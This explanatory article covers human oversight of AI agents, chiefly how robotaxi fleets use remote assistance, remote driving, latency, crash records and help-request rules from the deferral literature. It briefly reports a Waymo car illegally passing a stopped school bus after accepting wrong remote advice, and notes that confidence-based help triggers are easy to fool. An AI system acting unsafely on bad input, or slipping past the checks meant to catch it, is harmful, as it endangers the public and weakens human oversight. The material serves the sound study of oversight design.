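# Human Oversight of Deployed AI Agents: Handoffs Between Machine and Human Control, and How Robotaxi Fleets Use Remote Assistance

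## What human oversight of a working AI system involves

Human oversight of a deployed AI system means that people watch the system while it works, respond to its requests for help, approve or block its actions, or take over from it. Similar arrangements existed in process plants and airliners decades ago. Companies now use human oversight for software agents, customer service chatbots and robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Robotaxis are unusually well documented because regulators, crash investigators and a US senator have asked the companies that run them detailed questions.

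In a typical request for help, a driverless taxi might stop at a construction site because its software cannot tell which lane the oddly arranged traffic cones close. The software sends that question to an operations center, where a person looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional drawing of what the car has detected. The person rewinds the video if the scene is unclear, then answers that the cones close the left lane. The software weighs the answer against its own sensor data and drives on in the right lane. The cone question and the operator's screen come from *Fleet response*, an account by Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that leads the US robotaxi business. According to Waymo, the software keeps analyzing the scene while it waits and may find a way through before anyone answers. It may also keep the car stopped after an answer if that looks safer.

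The odd cones are the *trigger*, the condition that makes a system request human help. A *handoff* transfers a decision or control from machine to person, or back. Here the software hands over only a decision and still does all the driving. *Response time* is the time between the request and the answer. It includes the signal's travel time (*latency*), any wait for a free operator, and the operator's thinking time. Latency is probably the smallest of these. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its US centers and 250 for those abroad, so a round trip takes about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. A person will usually need longer than that to make sense of an unfamiliar street.

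Two older labels describe the person's role. With a *human in the loop*, the system waits for a person's input before it takes a given step, as when a coding agent pauses for permission to delete files. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Waymo's arrangement only partly fits these labels. The assistant is only loosely in the loop for the question about the cones, because the car may move on without an answer. For the rest of the trip nobody is on the loop, because Waymo's assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle.

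### Who drives, and who handles the fallback

Engineers describe how a driver and a machine divide the work of driving with a standard called J3016, written jointly by the engineering body SAE International and the International Organization for Standardization. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) uses the same terms in the rules whose approval it announced on April 28, 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

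California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines the *dynamic driving task* as everything a driver does in real time: steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, responding to what appears on it, planning maneuvers and signaling. The definition excludes choosing a destination and scheduling a trip. An *automated driving system* is the hardware and software that can perform the whole task on a sustained basis. Its *operational design domain* is the set of conditions the maker designed it for, such as certain roads, weather or hours of the day.

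When a car leaves that domain, or an important part fails, a human or the system must perform the *fallback*. A human can take over the driving. Otherwise, the human or the system brings the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. California's definition requires a stop but does not specify where, so a car stopped in a traffic lane can satisfy it, even if it creates a risk for the drivers behind it.

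Three of the six levels matter for oversight, and they differ in what they leave to the human:

- At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver supervises at every moment.
- At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task while it is on. The person in the driver's seat may attend to other things but must take over on request.
- At Level 4 the system performs the fallback as well, and reaches a minimal risk condition without a human.

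Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, explained the boundaries between levels in an interview, SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). General Motors' Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but it is Level 2 because it does not detect and respond to everything on the road and does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong, so the driver must be ready with or without notice. A Level 3 system does give notice, and Wendling said it must get through any time-critical situation before passing control, because turning a car over to a person in the middle of an emergency makes no sense. She illustrated the border with Level 4 with a failure on a bridge that has no shoulder. A Level 3 car may be able to pull over by itself on many roads, but its maker cannot promise a safe stop on that bridge, so the car still needs a person.

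Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel are Level 4 by design. SAE International defines its levels of driving automation by the roles that designers intend for the human and the machine, regardless of what either does on the road. A driver who ignores traffic while using adaptive cruise control, for example, still has the role of driver. Similarly, a Level 4 label describes what the maker intends the car to do when it gets stuck, and isn't evidence that the car does it.

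### Watching, advising and driving from a distance

A vehicle's level of automation can depend on what a remote human does. Wendling gives the example of a car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle that it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into the oncoming lane. If a person in the operations center steers the car around the obstacle using a joystick and the car's cameras, that is *remote driving*, which by Wendling's account makes the vehicle Level 3. If the person instead sends an instruction to go around and the software carries it out, that is *remote assistance*, and the vehicle is Level 4, even though the car follows much the same path.

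The California rules make the same distinction. A remote driver performs some or all of the driving task or the fallback in real time. A remote assistant supplies information or advice, can give the car revised goals, and can alert it that it needs to fall back to a stop.

*Remote monitoring*, which means watching a car from a distance, is harder to classify because it depends on what the watcher is there to do. The British standards body BSI (2023) counts a person who monitors the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention" as engaged in remote driving, even if they never touch a control, and it excludes such interventions from remote assistance. California's text seems to differ, since a person who prompts the car to stop can still count as an assistant. An employee who watches a video feed with a finger on a stop button would then be a remote driver under BSI's definition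 and perhaps a remote assistant under California's, a difference that comparing companies by job title would miss.

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven large US operators of self-driving vehicles: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. According to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which draws on their replies, all seven rely on remote assistants. These assistants generally do not steer, brake or accelerate, though Tesla lets its staff drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour.

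### How large the services are

In February 2026 Waymo reported a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, more than 400,000 rides a week, and about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time. By October the fleet had reached roughly 4,000 cars, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). The article relayed a report by the news site Semafor, whose unnamed sources also spoke of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. At the end of October Waymo was operating in 15 US cities and listed 15 more as next, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026).

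The most exact figures come from trip data that the California Public Utilities Commission collects from robotaxi companies. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) used these data to count 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026. That is about 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year before. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state in the third quarter. Tesla's service is much smaller. Its cars drove a little over 3.3 million miles without a supervisor aboard between the service's start in June 2025 and October 2026.

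All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their remote staff step in, but the California data give part of the answer for Waymo. Hubbard found 161,824 stops in the third quarter in which the remote team helped a car, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. That is one stop for every 25 rides, or one every 49 seconds on average. Because the figure covers only stops, it may leave out questions that staff answered while a car was moving. It also doesn't reflect difficulty, since a two-second confirmation counts the same as a complicated encounter with a fire engine. Mileage rose 18% from the second quarter while the rate per mile stayed the same, so the demand for help grew in proportion to the driving, though two quarters are too few to establish a trend.

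### Why rare involvement is a problem

A single car needs help about once every 200 miles, and its maker wants it to need help less often. Reducing the need for help creates a problem much older than robotaxis. As a machine improves, the cases it cannot handle become fewer and stranger, and the people the company keeps to handle them have less practice and know less about what is going on.

*Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic statement of the argument. Its author, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge observed that designers often regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove the job, but leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of the hardest tasks, the ones they could not work out how to automate.

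Manual skill fades when operators stop using it. A practiced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and swings around the target. After months of watching an automatic controller, a practiced operator may perform like an inexperienced one, and then cannot easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own actions. A takeover also calls for more skill than a normal day's work, because it usually happens when something has already gone wrong. Knowledge fades in a similar way, since people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the experience of staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience.

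The operator also lacks context. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who has to act at once has no time to do this and must decide with minimal information.

Having the operator watch all the time does not solve this. Laboratory experiments had shown by 1950 that people pay poor attention to a display on which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge also objected that even a perfectly attentive operator could not fully check the computer's decisions. The company installed the computer because it makes those decisions better or faster than a person, so in real time a person can judge at most whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

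*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on other people's studies, and the argument applies only partly to robotaxis. Bainbridge's operator looks after one plant, while a remote assistant serves a whole fleet. With a stop every 49 seconds in California alone, the assistants as a group get plenty of practice at routine questions. Bainbridge recognized that operators who deal with frequent alarms stay experienced.

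Assistants shared across a fleet still lack context, however. An assistant connects to each car without having followed its trip, on a street that may be unfamiliar, with traffic waiting behind. Crashes also remain rare for the average assistant. Waymo sends post-collision work and coordination with emergency responders to a separate team in the United States, which should at least concentrate the rare cases among fewer people.

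Bainbridge advised having a machine shut down automatically where that is simple and inexpensive, so that a human does not have to take over in a rush. Cars can do this more easily than many of the systems Bainbridge had in mind. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a taxi can usually stop, although it then blocks a lane. This makes it feasible to run a fleet with nobody watching each car.

### The decisions a designer faces

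Whoever sets up human oversight of a fleet has to settle at least these matters:

1. What the remote human may do: advise the system, approve its proposals, or drive.
2. When the machine should ask. Frequent requests swamp the staff, and infrequent ones leave the software to act on poor guesses.
3. How a handoff runs, from the request to the moment the machine resumes by itself.
4. What the operator needs in order to answer well or take over, including the view of the scene, the training and the time.
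5. What protects the public when the human gives a wrong answer.
6. How many operators the fleet needs, on a normal day and on a day when many cars ask at once.
7. What the system does when no human answers in time.

The answers depend on one another. If a car can wait safely at the curb, replies can be slower, so its owner can employ fewer people to give them. A company that lets its staff drive remotely needs faster connections than one whose staff only answer questions.

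The same issues arise with software agents. An agent often makes its request through an *approval prompt*, where a person must permit an action before the agent carries it out, and an agent that stops to be safe may leave a database half changed. In customer service, a chatbot hands a person, who may be upset or in danger, over to human staff. In all of these settings, the company and usually a regulator also have to find out whether the oversight works in practice. This requires measurements that most robotaxi companies have so far kept private.

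## Choosing what the remote human may do: advise, approve or drive

Companies that run driverless vehicles give their remote staff very different amounts of authority. Some staff only answer questions about what a camera shows, while others can steer the car. The arrangements that companies described in 2026 fall into five grades:

1. Answer a factual question, such as whether traffic cones close the left lane or whether anyone is still in the car.
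2. Approve a plan. The software proposes a maneuver outside its normal rules, and the human accepts or rejects it.
3. Suggest a path around an obstacle, which the software may follow, change or ignore.
4. Command a small movement, such as rolling forward a short distance at walking pace or slower.
5. Drive the vehicle, controlling its steering, brakes and speed in real time.

When a remote human answers questions, approves actions or makes suggestions, the driving system still makes the final decision. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the remote staff of Aurora, a driverless-truck company, to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. The truck acts on a suggestion only if and when it finds a safe way to do so. In its own letter to Senator Markey, Waymo described a remote assistant suggesting a route to a car that had spotted a cyclist who would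 soon be in the way. The car waited until the road was clear, then backed up to make room. The assistant proposed merging again, and the car merged.

If a remote human makes a mistake while commanding a movement or driving, the vehicle carries it out directly unless the company has added a separate check, such as automatic braking for obstacles. How much authority the company gives the human therefore also determines how many safeguards can keep a human error from causing a crash.

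### What each company permits

All seven companies that Markey questioned described the powers of their remote staff in letters from February and March 2026. The table shows their stated policies.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | No remote control of steering, braking or acceleration |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | No access to the controls for speed, braking, steering or path |
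| Motional | Approve a plan, suggest a path, direct the car to move or stop | The software acts only if it finds the maneuver safe |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | The software overrides risky input |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | The software decides whether and how to act |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths; in one rare situation, prompt a short movement | Movement at 2 mph with fixed steering angles; unused outside training as of February 2026 |
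| Tesla | Advise, change the path or destination, nudge the car forward or back, drive | Takes control only at 2 mph or less; drives at up to 10 mph |

Six of the seven companies rule out remote driving. Their arrangements are similar, but different job titles make this hard to see. Motional told Markey that it does not use "remote assistance operators", but its letter describes remote agents who do the same job, approving plans and suggesting paths. For example, when one of its cars meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup area, the car stops and sends the agent a proposed plan. The agent may approve it or suggest something else, such as two consecutive lane changes to get around the blockage.

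The questions that staff answer can change as the software improves. Motional wrote that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that this share had since fallen to about 6% because its cars had become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. These are shares of all interactions, so they don't show whether the cars request help less often. But they suggest that a company should regularly review its staff's powers, because the problems that justified a given power may have gone away.

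A company can also give different remote workers different levels of authority. Waymo's remote agents handle tasks ranging from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and they must pass a certification test for each type of request. Waymo's systems allow access to each tool only from accounts with the matching certificate.

Waymo's one movement tool is hard to classify. It is meant for a car that has stopped on a high-speed road in the lane next to the shoulder. A specially trained employee in the United States could prompt the car to move at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo does not regard this as remote driving, but choosing when a car moves and at what angle comes close to remote driving under California's definition. The classification depends largely on whether the software still detects obstacles during the movement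 and can reject the prompt, which Waymo did not explain in the letter. The certification company TÜV SÜD checked in 2025 whether Waymo's activities counted as remote assistance, and Waymo reports that its practices matched the guide published by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body. Aurora, a member of the consortium, led the work on the definitions.

Tesla gives its staff the widest powers. According to Tesla's letter, they can talk to riders, advise the car, change its path or destination, restart its systems and nudge it a short distance in either direction. If all of that fails, they may drive it, which Tesla calls a "last resort". An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, though elsewhere in the letter Tesla says the car must be stationary. The software then limits the car to 10 mph. The car also limits acceleration, and it checks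 the connection and its own condition before it accepts a command. Tesla does not list automatic braking for obstacles among these protections.

Much less information is available about Chinese fleets. Miller (2026), in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*, writes that remote operators can drive the vehicles at Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, and at its competitor WeRide. Waymo likewise told Markey that some US and Chinese companies use remote driving, but Waymo competes with them and has an interest in distinguishing itself. Neither source covers speed limits or how often Chinese operators take control, so it's unclear whether they drive remotely only as a last resort, as at Tesla, or more routinely.

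### Why delay matters more for driving than for advice

A remote driver sees the road as it was when the video signal left the car, and the driver's command takes more time to travel back. During a round trip of 300 milliseconds, a car travels about 1.3 meters at 10 mph and 4 meters at 30 mph.

The operator's reaction time adds to this delay. If an operator needs one second to notice a hazard and brake (an assumption for illustration), a car at 10 mph travels 5.8 meters before the brakes respond, and a car at 30 mph travels 17.4 meters. Delay also makes steering harder, because the operator corrects for a position the car has already left, sees the result late, and can easily overcorrect.

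Delay matters much less for advice. If cones close the left lane, they will almost certainly still close it half a second later. Waymo wrote that advice arrives, on average, "a matter of seconds" after a request, so an extra tenth of a second on the line from the Philippines makes little difference. The driving system can also reject outdated advice. Zoox made the same argument to Markey, adding that its staff do not have to respond in real time to prevent a collision.

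This argument works well for questions with stable answers, such as "Is this lane closed?", and poorly for questions whose answers may change within a second, such as "Is there a gap in the traffic?" An advice-only service should leave the second kind to the car. Waymo's statement that its requests are not designed to help with real-time collision avoidance is consistent with this.

The next table converts the companies' reported delays into distances. The Waymo figures are medians from its letter. The others come from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which asked the companies follow-up questions. The round trip is twice the one-way figure, except for Motional, which reported each direction separately.

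| Connection | One way | Round trip | Distance at 10 mph | Distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, typical | 100–140 ms | 200–280 ms | 0.9–1.3 m | 2.7–3.8 m |
| Waymo, US centers | 150 ms | 300 ms | 1.3 m | 4.0 m |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | 380 ms | 1.7 m | 5.1 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 400 ms | 1.8 m | 5.4 m |
| Waymo, centers abroad | 250 ms | 500 ms | 2.2 m | 6.7 m |
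| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 666 ms | 3.0 m | 8.9 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 1,000 ms | 4.5 m | 13.4 m |

The distances are hypothetical, because none of these companies lets its staff drive at such speeds, but they show what a remote driver would face on the same connections. The comparison between companies is rough, since it mixes medians with worst cases, and in Motional's figures the two directions differ by a factor of almost four.

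Aurora and Tesla gave Markey's office no figures for connection delay. This matters little for Aurora, because its remote staff only advise. Delay matters most for Tesla, the only one of the seven companies whose remote staff drive, but there is no public figure for it.

Markey's office warns that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, citing a 2019 conference paper on the subject by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues. The office acknowledges that no research or federal standard sets a latency limit for remote assistance, and it does not specify whether the 300 milliseconds is a one-way or round-trip delay. Waymo's median connection within the United States would reach 300 milliseconds if the figure is round-trip, but only Motional's video link and the two worst cases would if it is one-way.

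A single threshold for delay is a crude guide because the distance a car travels during the delay depends on its speed. At 2 mph, a car travels only 27 centimeters in 300 milliseconds. A regulator who wanted to limit the risk would do better to cap the distance traveled during the delay. A company could then meet the limit by using a faster connection or driving the car more slowly.

The office is also concerned that late advice could leave a car in danger. In an advice-only service, this could happen only if the car depended on the human for its safety, and all seven companies deny that their cars do. Their denial assumes that the software catches bad advice, which it does not always do. For example, a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

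### Tesla's crashes under remote driving

Tesla's crash reports are the only public record of how remote driving has gone wrong at these seven companies. Companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Tesla at first withheld its crash descriptions as confidential, then released all 17 in May 2026. Two described crashes that happened while a remote human was driving, and Tesla has reported three more since.

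In July 2025, a Tesla in Austin, Texas, would not move forward, and the safety monitor in the car asked for support. The remote operator took control, turned left across the street, drove up a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, a safety monitor in Austin asked for help with navigation. The operator took over while the car was stopped, drove straight ahead and hit a temporary construction barricade at about 9 mph, scraping a fender and a tire. These details come from Alvarez (2026), *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, which condenses Tesla's descriptions, and from Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*.

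The Houston crash happened in May 2026 and became public in July. A car needed help leaving a dead-end residential road. It went onto a grassy slope and struck a hidden tree stump at 2 mph while the remote operator was trying to recover it. In *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows*, Lambert (2026) then found two more cases from August. In Dallas, an operator tried to move a car stuck between a concrete mixer truck and a parked SUV, and touched the SUV at about 0.4 mph. In Austin, an operator driving through an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster hit the dumpster at about 1 mph.

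Accounts differ on whether the fence crash hurt anyone. Particle.news' *Unredacted NHTSA Reports Show Tesla Robotaxi Crashes Under Remote Control* says the safety monitor reported minor injuries. In the descriptions that Alvarez collected, the only monitor who reported pain and sought a medical evaluation was in a different car that an SUV rear-ended the same month. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counts two injury crashes with safety monitors aboard. The fence crash could be the second, but Tesla's description, as Alvarez gives it, mentions no injury. The car in the fence crash had no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

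All five crashes took place below the 10 mph maximum that Tesla described to Markey. The cap limits damage well because a car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed. At 10 mph, a car has a ninth of the energy it has at 30 mph. The cap does less to prevent mistakes, since an operator who misjudges the width of an alley will hit a dumpster even at 1 mph.

Delay probably does not explain most of these crashes. In 300 milliseconds, a car moves about 13 centimeters at 1 mph and about 5 centimeters at 0.4 mph. The operators in Dallas and in the Austin alley had very little room, so even those distances might have mattered slightly, but a poor view of the gap seems a likelier cause. The Houston operator would have hit a hidden stump even with a perfect connection. Delay could have played a larger part in the two crashes at 8 and 9 mph, where a car moves more than a meter in 300 milliseconds.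 It is impossible to tell without Tesla's latency figures.

Each car hit something stationary: a fence, a barricade, a stump, a parked SUV and a dumpster. Driving systems routinely detect most of these. Either Tesla's software does not brake for obstacles while a human drives remotely, or it failed to brake in these cases. In an advice-only service, the software would have had to accept the human's suggested path before following it, and might have rejected it.

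However, Tesla's crash reports don't show how often remote takeovers fail, because they leave out the successful ones. Lambert points out that every remote takeover in the reports ended in a collision, and Loynds (2026) repeats the point in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, but this would be true of any collection of crash reports. Calculating a failure rate would require the total number of takeovers, which Tesla keeps private.

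Motorhead counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes since July 2025, and five of them, about 12%, happened under remote driving. If remote driving is as rare as Tesla says, and never faster than 10 mph, it must account for a tiny share of the fleet's miles. On this rough comparison, it has probably led to many more crashes per mile than the software's own driving. Part of the difference arises because remote drivers take over in cramped places where the software could not continue. Three of the five crashes happened at 2 mph or less.

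Motorhead also searched more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021 and found none in which a remote operator was driving. This supports both companies' statements that they do not drive remotely. It can't show that advice is safer than remote driving, because a company with no remote drivers will have no remote-driving crashes. Mistakes by its remote staff would appear in the reports as bad advice.

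Counting such crashes requires reading the report descriptions. Tesla marked a remote operator in the relevant field of only three of the five reports and, according to Motorhead, listed the driving system as engaged in all five. A search of the coded data alone would miss the fence and barricade crashes.

### Freeing a stuck car, or leaving it where it is

Tesla defends remote driving on the grounds that a stuck car can be a hazard and that its remote staff can move a badly placed car promptly, without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. Miller counts blocked traffic and stranded passengers among the harms of driverless cars that freeze, and sees remote advice as a remedy. But if remote staff can only advise, a car stays where it is when its software can't find a way to follow the advice. Motional told Markey that in such cases its car remains stopped and the company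 may send field staff.

Waymo's movement tool suggests that Tesla is right that remote operators sometimes need to move a car. Waymo firmly opposes remote driving, yet it decided that a human might need to move a car stopped in a lane of a fast road. It gave that human far less power than Tesla gives its operators. The tool works in only one type of situation, at one speed and with fixed steering angles.

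Vehicle design could make the problem more pressing. Tesla began commercial service with its Cybercab in Austin on September 3, 2026, and NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the vehicle lacks a permanently attached steering wheel, gas pedal and brake pedal. An employee who reaches a stuck Cybercab can't just get in and drive it away, so Tesla needs a remote driver, some kind of detachable control, or a tow truck.

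Tesla says it drives cars remotely to avoid a long wait for someone to reach them. That reason fits its first two remote-driving crashes less well, because both cars already had a safety monitor aboard. Whether the monitor could have moved the car by hand depends on where they sat and what Tesla allowed.

The case for advice alone is that the driving system can reject a human mistake before it causes harm. Electrek adds that a remote driver has a limited view and no physical feel for the car, and the Houston slope is a fair example of both. Advice-only designs also give an attacker less control. Aurora argues that neither its staff nor an intruder can drive its trucks remotely, because the trucks have no remote controls for steering, braking or acceleration. An intruder could still send false advice, but the truck would check it. Tesla protects its remote controls with encrypted connections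 and hardware keys for its operators, which makes an intrusion harder, but an intruder who got in could still drive the car.

A company can give remote staff different authority in different situations. It could let them advise by default, let them move a car slowly over a short distance when it blocks a dangerous lane, and keep automatic braking on throughout. This would free many stuck cars while keeping the check that seems to have been missing or ineffective in Tesla's crashes. If a car's sensors have failed, or its software detects an obstacle that isn't there, somebody would still have to override the software or go to the car.

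How much override is worth allowing depends on how long cars block the road under each arrangement and how often a remote recovery ends in a collision. No company has published either figure. Tesla could calculate the collision rate from its logs, since it records every remote action.

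## Deciding when the machine should ask for help

A remote operator can help a car only after connecting to it, and in most fleets the car's software starts that connection. Tesla's operators, for example, work through a queue of help requests, and Tesla told Senator Markey that they cannot connect to a car at will. A car that doesn't request help when it needs it will therefore usually get none, but unnecessary requests occupy operators whom another car may need.

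### What sets off a request

The most familiar trigger is low confidence, when the software cannot settle on one interpretation of the scene. Interiano gives an unusual road closure as an example for Aurora's trucks. Nuro's cars ask for help when they meet "uncertainty or unusual situations". Motional's cars have usually stopped or slowed to a crawl by the time a remote agent gets involved.

May Mobility says its software instead requests help when a maneuver it proposes may take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". Such a trigger doesn't need a confidence estimate. If engineers decide in advance that crossing a double yellow line requires approval, the car requests it even when the software rates the maneuver as safe.

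A designer can use a timer to make a car ask for help after a fixed time without progress. Without one, a car may correctly identify a parked delivery van and still wait behind it for twenty minutes. None of the seven companies told Markey how long its cars wait before asking.

Faults and collisions call for an alert more than a question. Waymo designs its collision alerts to reach an operator in about 100 milliseconds, and the operator confirms whether a crash happened. The car is designed to pull over with or without that confirmation.

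Finally, a rider can ask for help, as in Tesla's cars. Riders may notice things the software misses, such as a strange smell or a police officer shouting at the car.

Low confidence is the only one of these triggers that depends on the software's estimate of its own reliability. This makes it the easiest trigger to fool, but also the most flexible, since it can respond to situations nobody listed in advance.

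### A rule for asking

We can use a simple model of losses to work out how unsure the software should be before it asks for help. Let *p* be the chance that the machine decides wrongly by itself, and *q* the chance that a human decides wrongly. Let *C* be the loss from a wrong decision and *c* the loss from asking, which includes the operator's time and the delay to the riders and the traffic behind the car.

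If the machine decides alone, its expected cost is *pC*. If it asks, it pays *c* for certain and still faces an expected cost of *qC*, because humans make mistakes too. It should therefore ask when

*pC* > *c* + *qC*

Dividing both sides by *C* gives the threshold: ask when *p* is greater than *q* + *c*/*C*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an error causes a loss of 1,000 units, asking causes a loss of 5, and the human is wrong 0.5% of the time. The threshold is 0.005 + 5/1,000, or 1%. A car with a 2% chance of error should ask, since its expected loss is 20 if it acts alone and 10 if it asks. If many cars are waiting for an operator and the longer delay raises the loss from asking to 25, the threshold rises to 3%, and the same car should go ahead by itself.

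| Cost of an error | Cost of asking | Human error rate | Ask when the machine's chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 25 | 0.5% | 3% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 100,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.505% |

Using a single confidence cutoff for every kind of question is therefore a mistake. A car choosing between two places to drop off a passenger can tolerate much more doubt than a car deciding whether a railroad crossing is clear. The last row also shows that no matter how harmful errors become, the threshold never falls below the human's own error rate, because there is no point in asking someone who is more likely to be wrong.

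In this simplified model, human and machine errors are equally harmful, and the car must either act now or ask. A real car can also wait, and its chance of error may fall if a truck blocking its view moves. If the driving system checks the human's answer before acting, *q* should be the error rate that remains after the check.

### Declining, deferring and asking

The rule grew out of research on pattern recognition. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow, a researcher at IBM, studied when a program that classifies patterns should decline to answer. Chow's rule is to decline when the expected loss from the program's best answer exceeds a fixed loss from declining. In the notation above, *q* is zero, and *c* has to include any loss from what happens after the program declines.

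Often nobody can state that cost, for example by saying how many minutes of blocked traffic are as bad as one scraped fender. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) compared Chow's approach with two that don't require it. One caps the error rate among the cases the program decides, and has it decide as many as possible within that cap. The other fixes the share of cases the program must decide, and minimizes the errors among them. They proved that the best strategy has the same form under all three approaches: estimate the expected cost of error in each case, and decline the cases above a cutoff.

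This is convenient for a fleet, which can work out how many questions its operators can answer and set the cutoff to match. The software's score then only has to rank cases correctly from safest to riskiest, and doesn't have to be an accurate probability.

Chow's rule applies the same penalty for handing over a case no matter who receives it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced this penalty with the actual error of the person who decides next, and called the result *learning to defer*. In their example, a program that detects skin cancer is poor at recognizing melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, it would pass all such cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the program should answer itself. Chow's rule is the special case in which the human's expected error is the same every time. Madras and colleagues tested their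 method on partly synthetic data with simulated decision-makers, so their results are weak evidence of how real doctors or operators would perform.

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved that, when asking carries no penalty, the best policy is to defer whenever the machine's expected error is at least as high as the expert's. They note that a designer can add a penalty for each question, which gives the rule above. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) likewise sets the loss from deferring at a weight times the expert's error plus a fixed penalty, which averages *qC* + *c*.

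Mozannar and Sontag also designed a way to train one model that both answers and decides when to defer. They proved that a model that minimizes their training objective follows the best deferral policy. The proof assumes the model can represent any function, which no real model can. Training also requires examples of the expert's decisions. A fleet that logs every human answer has plenty of examples, but it must also find out which answers were right.

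A simpler method is to train the machine by itself, estimate its confidence and the expert's, and let whichever is more confident decide. Mozannar and Sontag argue that this wastes the machine's limited capacity on cases the expert would handle anyway. They compared the methods on small photographs, with a simulated human who was right about 95.2% of the time. Human and machine together were 96.3% accurate with their best version and 95.1% accurate with the simpler method, which was no better than the human alone. But their version sent 48% of the images to the human, compared with 21% for the simpler method, and the comparison did not penalize asking. By the cost rule, the extra questions are worth it only if one question costs less than about 4% as much as one error.

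In all of this work, either the machine or the human makes the decision. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, object that this restricts the expert to making predictions. They instead pair an ordinary model with a second model that also takes the expert's feedback as input, and derive the best policy for when to use the second one. This is closer to what a robotaxi does when it weighs an operator's answer against its own sensor data.

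### Robots with a guaranteed success rate

A designer may prefer to promise a success rate and have the robot ask as often as that requires. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, did this with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of plausible answers. They give the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic and a metal bowl are on the counter. It proceeds as follows:

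1. A language model writes down four possible next steps, plus a fifth option for anything not listed, and scores each from 0 to 1.
2. The robot keeps every option whose score is above a cutoff.
3. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

The researchers set the cutoff using about 400 practice scenarios with known right answers. In each, they measure how far the right answer's score falls short of 1. For a target of 85% success, the basic method sorts these shortfalls and takes the 341st smallest as the cutoff. The robot then keeps any option with a shortfall no larger than that. Ren and colleagues tighten the cutoff somewhat, so that the robot meets the 85% target with 99% probability over the draw of practice scenarios.

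The guarantee holds even when the model's scores are inaccurate, because the planner then asks for help more often. With a model strongly biased toward certain answer letters, the planner still met its target, but it needed help in 86% of cases, up from 67% with the original model.

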